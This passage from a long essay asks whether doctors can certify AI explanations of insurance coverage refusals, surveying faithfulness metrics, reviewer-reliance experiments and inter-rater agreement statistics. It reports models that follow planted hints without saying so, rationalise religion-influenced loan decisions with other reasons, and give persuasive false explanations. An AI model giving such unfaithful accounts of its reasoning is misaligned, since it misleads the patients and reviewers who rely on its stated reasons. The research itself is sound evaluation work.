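Sufficiency is how far the model's confidence falls when it receives only the cited passages, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is how far its confidence falls when those passages are removed, so a high value is good. A passage that is sufficient in this technical sense may lead the model to recommend refusal without justifying that refusal under the insurer's policy.

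Suppose the system cites two passages from the arthritis file, and a tester runs it on four versions of that file.

| Input | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Full file | 0.90 |
| Cited passages only | 0.86 |
| File without the cited passages | 0.60 |
| Blank file | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The system is almost as confident in its recommendation when it sees only the cited passages, and much less confident when they are removed. Both results suggest that the passages mattered.

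Comparison with the blank file puts both measures on a common scale, where higher is better. The full file raises the probability of refusal by 0.40 over the blank one. The cited passages alone raise it by 0.36, which gives a normalised sufficiency of 0.90. Removing them from the full file lowers it by 0.30, which gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75.

Low comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. If the probability of refusal stayed at 0.89 without the cited passages, the system might be relying on the name of the clinic, or it might be using the same six weeks recorded in a medication list on another page. Removing text can also change the model's output simply because the remaining file is so unlike its training material. DeYoung and colleagues offered their measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Jacovi and Goldberg expect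 no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model's process. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which kinds of case.

### Ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights

Extracted passages can score well on these measures and still give an expert almost nothing to check. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found that a state violated someone's rights under the European Convention. The classifier was based on LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text. Its F1 score, a common measure of classification performance, was 0.77 out of 1.

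The researchers used two methods to extract the passages behind the classifier's predictions. MaRC adjusts a mask over the text until the visible part is short, made up of connected stretches, and enough to preserve the prediction. Hiding that part must also weaken the prediction. ISR scores the words with seven techniques and, for each case, chooses the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

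The expert evaluation covered ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One legal expert read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the finding. A second expert then judged the passages from MaRC, ISR and the first expert without seeing the surrounding text. For each set, the second expert decided whether the passages supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

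| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both expert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC scored well above random selection on both measures of faithfulness, but its passages failed both expert tests in seven of the ten cases. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28". Others stopped just before an important legal fact. The human expert selected whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches, which preserved the order of events. These selections were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, against 5,183), but the judging expert found them far more sufficient. MaRC's problem was therefore its choice of text, and selecting more text would not necessarily have helped.

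The study is limited because its main evaluation used only ten cases and a single expert judge. Namazov and colleagues explain that expert annotation cost them thousands of euros. A preliminary round provides some support for the result. A team of legal experts labelled individual passages from five other cases by majority vote, and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

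The conditions were also harsher than in an insurer's office, because the judging expert, unlike a medical director, could not open the file and read the rest of the sentence around a highlighted fragment. LEGAL-BERT is small and old by current standards, and a modern language model asked to quote its evidence would probably return complete sentences.

MaRC's good faithfulness scores also warrant some caution, because the method searches for passages that satisfy nearly the same criteria on which the researchers then scored it. The researchers also ran a test that removes the words a method marks as important, retrains the classifier and measures how far its performance drops. ISR did better than MaRC on that test, and neither was the best method. A supplier could therefore make its explanations look more or less faithful by choosing the test.

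### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model can write its explanation in full sentences, which solves the problem of unreadable fragments. The medical director can check "6 weeks" against the pharmacy record far more easily than a fragment like "stated that, based". But a model can also write a fluent reason that had little to do with its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out what faithful written reasoning would require. Information from the question should reach the answer only through the reasoning. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer. It must also be complete, meaning that it contains everything in the question that affected the answer, and necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

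To test whether explanations are complete, researchers often add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes adding a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. With the hint, the models chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so about half the time. In the arthritis file, a nurse's note recommending denial might have a similar effect. The model could follow the note but explain the denial as a conclusion from the pharmacy record.

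Earlier results were similar. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When these models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

Reasoning models often hide this working text from the user, so a reviewer may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the working with the answers for 12 models whose working is available. Young collected 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, these words appeared in the working but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. By this measure, someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases, while someone who also read the working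 would have missed it in 11.8%. However, a keyword search can miss a paraphrase, and a text can mention a hint without saying that the model relied on it.

The hints in these experiments are artificial, and following an explicit statement about the correct answer is arguably just obedience. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that occur in ordinary use. They had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions, using pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic. For every model, they found at least one characteristic that changed its decisions but that it seldom gave as a reason.

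Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. In the pairs where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

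A loan officer reviewing the rejected application would find a correct debt ratio and a reasonable concern about it, but nothing to suggest that religion influenced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found the pattern only by comparing many pairs of applications, and their method can detect only the characteristics it tests. An unmentioned influence is not necessarily unfair, and the rewritten applications may have differed in small ways the researchers did not intend.

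Other researchers remove the reasons a model gives and check whether its answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions and found that removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and a model cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. Afolabi and colleagues also removed individual reasoning steps and found that only about 10% of them changed the answer.

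These percentages probably overstate how unfaithful the explanations are. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a careful doctor would mention all of them, even if any one would have been enough. Removing one clue at a time would then not change the answer. This could also explain why, in the study by Bolla and colleagues, cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). The researchers suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Both accounts fit their finding that the cited concepts mattered least on easy questions.

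The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to a particular insurer's system. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the working text ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across the models Young tested. Young also reports that measured faithfulness can shift by up to 30 percentage points depending on how the reasoning is classified. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than the ones studied. But the omissions occur across many developers' models, so an insurer would need evidence about its own system before telling patients that the stated reason was the real one.

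### What an expert can sign for

A medical director can use the file and the policy to certify that an explanation is correct. The director can also certify that its reasons are sufficient under the policy, but only after searching the record for grounds for an exception, such as liver damage. Judging plausibility requires only reading the explanation, and certifying only plausibility would not protect the patient. A convincing explanation may even make an error harder to notice, which the next section examines.

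The director cannot certify faithfulness by reading the file. They could instead experiment on the model by changing "6 weeks" to "14 weeks" in a copy of the record and running the system again. If the system still recommended refusal, the six weeks may not have been the real reason. But a single run would prove little, because language models can give different answers to the same input.

More thorough tests need many altered files, and some need access to the model's internal workings. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, note that most methods for studying those workings require specialist knowledge and direct access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies often keep the weights secret, so the work falls to the developer, the insurer's technical staff or an outside auditor. Their results would mostly show how often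 the system's explanations are faithful, which is useful but does not establish whether the explanation for one patient is faithful.

One can argue that patients do not need faithful explanations. Namazov and colleagues cite the sociologist Elena Esposito, who argues that the decision needs explaining, not the machine's internal process. Human reviewers may also give reasons that differ from their real motives, and an appeal usually depends on whether the stated reasons are sound. This argument is fairly strong for a single refusal. If the patient took methotrexate for six weeks and no exception applies, the insurer can defend the refusal regardless of how the system reached it.

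The argument is weaker for a system that processes thousands of requests. A hidden preference for or against certain clinics could affect decisions across all those requests, and reviewers who saw one well-argued refusal at a time would have little chance of discovering it. Some laws, such as the EU AI Act (Article 86), also give people a right to know how the system contributed to a decision, which a doctor cannot determine by checking the medical record.

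The statement the director signs should therefore be narrow. The director can confirm that the explanation is correct and sufficient, but should not certify that the system recommended refusal *because* of the six weeks unless someone has tested this.

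## How an explanation changes the expert's judgement

The second premise of certification is that an expert who checks an explanation can tell whether it is right or wrong. The explanation can affect this ability. It may make an error easier to find, because the medical director can use a reference such as "patient record, page 14" to check the source. It may also make the recommendation more persuasive, so the director accepts it more readily whether it is right or wrong.

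An expert's overall accuracy can rise even when explanations lead the expert to accept more wrong recommendations. Suppose a system recommends 100 refusals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, a director signs 64 of the right refusals and 8 of the wrong ones, deciding 76 cases correctly. With explanations, the director finds the system more convincing and signs 76 of the right refusals and 12 of the wrong ones. The director now decides 84 cases correctly, but four more patients lose a drug that the policy entitles them to. Researchers therefore have to report separately how often experts accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

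*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the recommendation. They give the example of an AI system that answers whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it answers "yes" without an explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall.

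Easy verification can make even a poor system useful. In another of their examples, an AI system classifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people see exactly when it is right. A person who would classify 80% of the images correctly without help accepts those answers and classifies the rest themselves. Their expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, which is higher than either would achieve alone.

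Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. People working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all five results where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score also outperformed both. The pattern supports the argument, although Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were known.

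Most explanations in the unsuccessful experiments showed which features had influenced the system, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending. A judge cannot tell from this whether the prediction is true. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.

They also discuss cases where the recommendation is right but the explanation is wrong. They count it as a mistake when a reader rejects the recommendation because of the bad explanation, since they are interested in the quality of the decision. Certification separates the decision from the explanation, since a director can uphold a refusal and still decline to sign the explanation for it.

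In the arthritis case, a reviewer can confirm the six weeks by checking page 14, but can't rule out an exception to the policy by checking any single page. Fok and Weld point out a similar asymmetry in the maze, where there may still be another way out if the path on the screen crosses a wall.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 participants and a simulated AI. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers on harder mazes but not on easy ones, because checking the explanation saved more work when the maze was harder. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to read and when a correct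 answer paid more.

These effects are unlikely to be the same size for doctors, because mazes have definite answers and a doctor has more at stake than a bonus payment. In the arthritis case, the account predicts that a busy director will verify the six weeks but not look for an exception, because the page reference makes only the week count easy to check.

### The radiology experiment

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several forms of explanation on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz series, giving 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

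The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with a brief rationale or none, five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. They left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those without AI, 9.7 over those shown ranked alternatives and 7.2 over those shown only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise when to follow the model and when to override it.

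Their figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 support this conclusion only in part. The table gives the share of radiologists' diagnoses that matched the model's. For ranked alternatives, it counts only matches with the top-ranked diagnosis.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Bare diagnosis | Ranked alternatives | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
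| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 80.0% of the time with ranked alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed it 30.6% of the time when it was wrong, so step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have made errors easier to find. The 30.4% figure comes from only four patient cases, because GPT-4 diagnosed the other 16 correctly in this format.

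Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and its top-ranked alternative was right in 65%. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so a format could have raised their accuracy just by making them more willing to follow the model.

To account for differences in the advice, Spitzer and colleagues separately analysed cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with ranked alternatives and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, compared with 77.6% without AI. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.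 When they included all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning still performed best. The format may therefore help, but the 12.2-point difference is a poor estimate of its effect.

The correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice, which is the most important result for certification. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through step-by-step reasoning, 90.8% of the radiologists' answers matched it if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong. In the other two formats, a wrong explanation reduced agreement with right diagnoses by 9 to 13 percentage points, but most radiologists still agreed.

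These radiologists were asked for a diagnosis, not for a verdict on the explanation, so they were not necessarily careless. Someone who noticed a false step could still agree with the conclusion, so the 94.0% is not the share of wrong explanations that they would have certified. It does mean that an expert's agreement with a decision is very weak evidence that the explanation is sound. An insurer whose doctors approved its refusals would still have to ask them separately whether the reasons in its letters were correct.

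### Screening innovations

Written reasons had a less encouraging effect in a field experiment on innovation funding. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas on health equity. They worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

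The experiment produced 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its recommendations to reject. AI recommendations led to better screening than no AI, both with and without rationales. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not improve screening quality over recommendations alone. Evaluators complied more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Rationales also appeared to make them more likely to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

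*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, separates objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, adding a rationale raised compliance by 12 percentage points, but it made no significant difference when the grounds were objective. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts. This is roughly consistent with the verification argument that a rationale can be more persuasive when the reader can't look up the answer.

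The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more on an objective recommendation to reject were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed weak reasons, or evaluators who already disagreed may have read more closely to justify overriding the AI.

Screening innovations differs from refusing a treatment in important ways. The screening decisions had no definite right answer, so their quality was harder to measure than in the radiology experiment. The experts were staff, sponsors and reviewers of the organisation running the competition, and did not need a professional licence. A medical director, by contrast, can consult a record and a written policy. But some coverage decisions also depend on judgement, such as whether a side effect was bad enough to count as intolerance, and a fluent rationale could influence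 those decisions in a similar way.

### Deliberately wrong explanations

Some experiments test whether readers can resist a false argument by deliberately giving them one. These have mostly used lay participants. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed language models to argue for assigned answers to difficult questions on topics such as physics and probability. Some participants talked to a model that always argued for the wrong answer, and others to one that always argued for the right answer.

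When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the consistently right one 67%. Without this feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, so they had not learned which to trust. A medical director may also lack such feedback, because few patients appeal a refusal and the director may never hear what happened to those who do.

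*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an older experiment, tested written false explanations. Its 1,192 participants rated their belief in true and false news headlines before and after seeing the output of GPT-3, another OpenAI model. The researchers had prompted GPT-3 to explain why true headlines were false and false ones true. Deceptive systems that gave such explanations were more convincing than honest systems.

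Professionals have more knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. Experiments with them tend to use a model's own errors, though researchers can control how many of these errors participants see. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong 30% of the time. The participants were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They saw the advice alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the system, or with both. Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of each explanation separately from the advice.

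Written explanations made participants more likely to accept wrong advice. The effect was clearest when the explanation was relatively accurate. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. The arthritis director faces the same combination if liver damage ended the patient's treatment, because the explanation is right about the six weeks but the refusal is wrong. Participants still preferred written explanations to heatmaps and believed the system that gave them was more accurate, although both systems used the same classifier.

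*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations that cite medical sources. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with extracts from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

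The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 110 of the 736 decisions, they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in 23 they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. What they thought of the sources was closely related to these changes:

| Situation | Desirable response | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Adopt the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
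| Physician right, AI wrong | Keep own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Trusting answers with supporting sources was sensible on average. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source appeared to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These counts are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing sources. Physicians who were already unsure may also have been more inclined to see support.

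This finding complicates the verification argument, because these physicians had assessed evidence before changing their minds. The evidence came from the system they were checking, and when its answers were wrong, the evidence seems to have made the physicians' judgement worse.

Showing doctors more of a model's reasoning may not protect them from being misled by its biased answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first saw a model's answer and later its step-by-step reasoning. When the answer was biased, their diagnoses often failed to improve or became worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so the size of the effect remains largely unknown.

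### Why the results differ

The form of the explanation may account for some of the disagreement. An explanation that argues for only one answer doesn't help the reader find objections. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared such explanations with ones that argued both for and against the AI's answer. Their participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

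| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only the arguments for and against an answer led people to accept more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones. Each group had just 25 people, and most could not solve the problems themselves, so the result may not hold for experts. But the idea would be easy to apply to the arthritis refusal. After mentioning the six weeks, the explanation could add, "The reason for stopping methotrexate has not been established." That would point the director to the information that could overturn the refusal.

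Ranked alternatives, by contrast, did badly in the radiology experiment, even though they also gave the reader more than one possible diagnosis. A list of alternatives does not necessarily include reasons to doubt the top diagnosis.

Explanations also take time and attention that the reader could have spent on the case. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds without one. They did not take significantly longer when the explanation was less correct, which suggests that errors seldom made them look more closely.

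Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, measured attention more directly by tracking the eyes of 16 hospital staff as they reviewed AI suggestions for changing nurses' shifts. When the suggestions came with short explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions and explanations rose. Staff accepted about as many suggestions as they did without explanations, 4.5 out of six. Looking less at the plan may have been efficient, and the experiment did not test whether staff missed errors. But if the same change occurred among medical directors, they would spend more of each review on the AI's paragraph and less on the patient's record.

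The ranked alternatives averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189, so length alone can't explain the radiology results. How much work the explanation leaves to the reader probably matters more. A doctor can compare each step of an argument with the scan, but a list of five diagnoses leaves most of the reasoning to the doctor.

Readers seem to benefit most when the explanation leads them to evidence they can assess themselves. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a data-analysis chatbot that links its claims to the analytic steps and results behind them. In crowdsourced experiments, participants who had these links tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, than participants did without an explanation. The links also exposed wrong claims better than program code did, presumably because they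 were easier to follow. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that explanations based on extracts from the evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice.

Heatmaps can also help doctors who know how to read the underlying image. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with AI advice alone. Kayser and colleagues found that adding a heatmap to a written explanation reduced the harm the text did when the advice was wrong.

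In all these cases, the reader could compare the AI's claim with something that might contradict it. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study were less able to do this, because the system had selected the extracts as well as the answer. An explanation that cites page 14 of the arthritis file has the same weakness. A director who finds the six weeks there may sign a wrongful refusal with more confidence than if the explanation had cited no page.

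## Agreement between reviewers

An insurer that wants to know how well its medical directors judge explanations could give two of them the same files and compare their verdicts. This would measure agreement, which is how often different people reach the same verdict on the same explanation. Consistency over time is how often one person reaches the same verdict when judging an explanation twice. Neither measures accuracy, which is how often the verdict is right. To measure accuracy, the insurer has to know which explanations are wrong, for instance because someone planted the errors, while agreement and consistency require only a second set of verdicts.

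Disagreement between two directors sets a minimum on their average error rate. If an explanation either deserves a signature or does not, then whenever two directors disagree, one of them must be wrong. Two directors who disagree on 26 files out of 100 made at least 26 mistakes between them, so their average error rate is at least 13%. But directors who agree on all 100 may have made no mistakes, or may have missed the same wrongful refusals. Low agreement is therefore good evidence against the premise that experts can tell wrong explanations from right ones, while high agreement is only weak evidence for it.

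### Correcting for chance

Suppose two directors separately review the same 100 explanations. They both approve 92, and each rejects four that the other approves. Their raw agreement is 92%, but two people who each approve 96% of explanations would agree most of the time even if they chose which ones to approve at random.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

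*kappa* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two directors would agree if they kept their own approval rates but distributed their verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse. By chance, both directors would approve 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216 of the explanations and both would reject 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, so chance agreement is 0.9232. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about −0.04.

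AC1, a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the average approval rate. In this example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0768, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768), or about 0.91.

The coefficients diverge because they estimate chance agreement differently when verdicts are one-sided. As approval rates approach 100%, so does chance agreement in Cohen's formula, which leaves the directors little room to do better than chance and lets a few verdicts determine the result. In Gwet's formula, chance agreement approaches zero, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. Gwet reasons that people guess only on difficult cases, and that near-unanimous approval suggests few cases were difficult.

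The first row of the table is the example above, and the others vary it.

| Both approve | Only A rejects | Only B rejects | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| 92 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 96% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Undefined | 1.00 |

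If the directors agree on four rejections instead of none, kappa rises from −0.04 to 0.65, while AC1 rises only from 0.91 to 0.95. This is a reason not to rely on AC1 alone for certification, because the rejections are what protect patients. But a kappa near zero does not show that the directors are careless. Their verdicts would be the same whether all eight explanations they rejected were wrong, in which case each director caught four errors that the other missed, or all eight were sound, in which case the rejections only delayed eight cases.

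If two medical directors approve every explanation, their raw agreement is 100% and their AC1 is 1, but kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero. An insurer could get this result from two diligent directors who happened to receive only sound explanations, or from two who never opened a file. If only one director approves everything, kappa is zero however carefully the other works.

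The insurer can avoid some of this confusion by publishing the counts and calculating agreement separately for approvals and rejections. In the original example, each director approved 96 explanations, and the other approved 92 of those, so agreement on approvals is 96%. Each director rejected four, and the other rejected none of those, so agreement on rejections is zero.

High agreement with a low kappa also occurs in real evaluations. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026), two physicians judged whether an AI model had correctly labelled the topic, purpose and risk level of health questions. Both found the label reasonable for 94% to 95% of questions, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Rajkomar and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the one-sided ratings and consider the consensus genuine. They may well be right, since they deliberately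 included many questions on which two AI models had disagreed. But the agreement figures can't confirm this, because two inattentive physicians could have produced similar ones. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports 97% identical scores on one criterion, with a kappa of −0.01.

### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's kappa suits two reviewers who choose between unordered categories, such as approve and reject. Other designs need other coefficients.

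| Ratings | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, ordered categories such as "wrong", "partly correct" and "correct" | Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one. |
| Three or more reviewers, the same number for every explanation, unordered categories | Fleiss's kappa |
| Any number of reviewers, with some ratings missing or an ordered or numerical scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
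| Almost all verdicts in one category | AC1, reported with kappa and the counts |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the explanations |

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same problem with one-sided verdicts. Both are about −0.04 in the example of 100 explanations. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed how far chatbots had recognised that a user was delusional. Alpha was negative for some of the chatbots on which the raters agreed most, because those chatbots' scores barely varied.

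The ICC can be calculated for a single reviewer or for the average of several. The average is more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If only one doctor signs each refusal, the single-reviewer figure is the relevant one.

### Comparing explanations of intensive-care risk

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, asked four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, to compare 50 pairs of explanations written by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each pair explained one prediction of whether an intensive-care patient would die. One explanation was based on individual measurements that had influenced the prediction, such as a creatinine result at hour 18, and the other on broader patterns, such as worsening kidney injury. For each criterion, the specialists chose the better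 explanation or declared a tie.

| Criterion | Question for the specialists | Fleiss's kappa | Majority preferred patterns / measurements / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Which better identifies clinical concepts instead of listing abnormal values? | 0.04 | 39 / 4 / 7 |
| Usefulness for action | Which would help more in deciding what to do next? | 0.18 | 23 / 9 / 18 |
| Faithfulness | Which more accurately conveys the analysis behind it? | −0.06 | 4 / 4 / 42 |

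Faithfulness here means that a text matches the analysis Claude received, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in the debate about explanations. The specialists compared the two, but could not tell whether the analysis correctly identified what had influenced the system's prediction.

Yeo and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how often the specialists declared ties. On faithfulness, one specialist declared 45 ties and another declared none. On reasoning, when two specialists both picked a winner, they picked the same one 68% of the time. But all four specialists mostly preferred the explanations based on patterns, and preferences that strong would produce about 64% agreement by chance. Even with ties excluded, then, the specialists showed little agreement on individual cases.

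As a group, the specialists still clearly preferred the pattern-based explanations on reasoning, with the majority choosing them in 39 of 50 cases. Expert ratings may be good enough to help an insurer choose between two AI systems even if the experts disagree about individual explanations, but certification depends on the individual explanations. The near-zero coefficients probably overstate how difficult certification is, because choosing the better of two reasonable texts is harder than noticing that one of them contradicts the patient's record.

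### Judging whether an answer is safe

Another study is closer to certification, because its reviewers gave a verdict on one answer at a time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from health conversations and had four AI models answer what was left. Two independent clinicians then judged 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated one aspect of safety, which was whether the model responded to the missing information by expressing uncertainty or asking a question, or gave a confident answer anyway.

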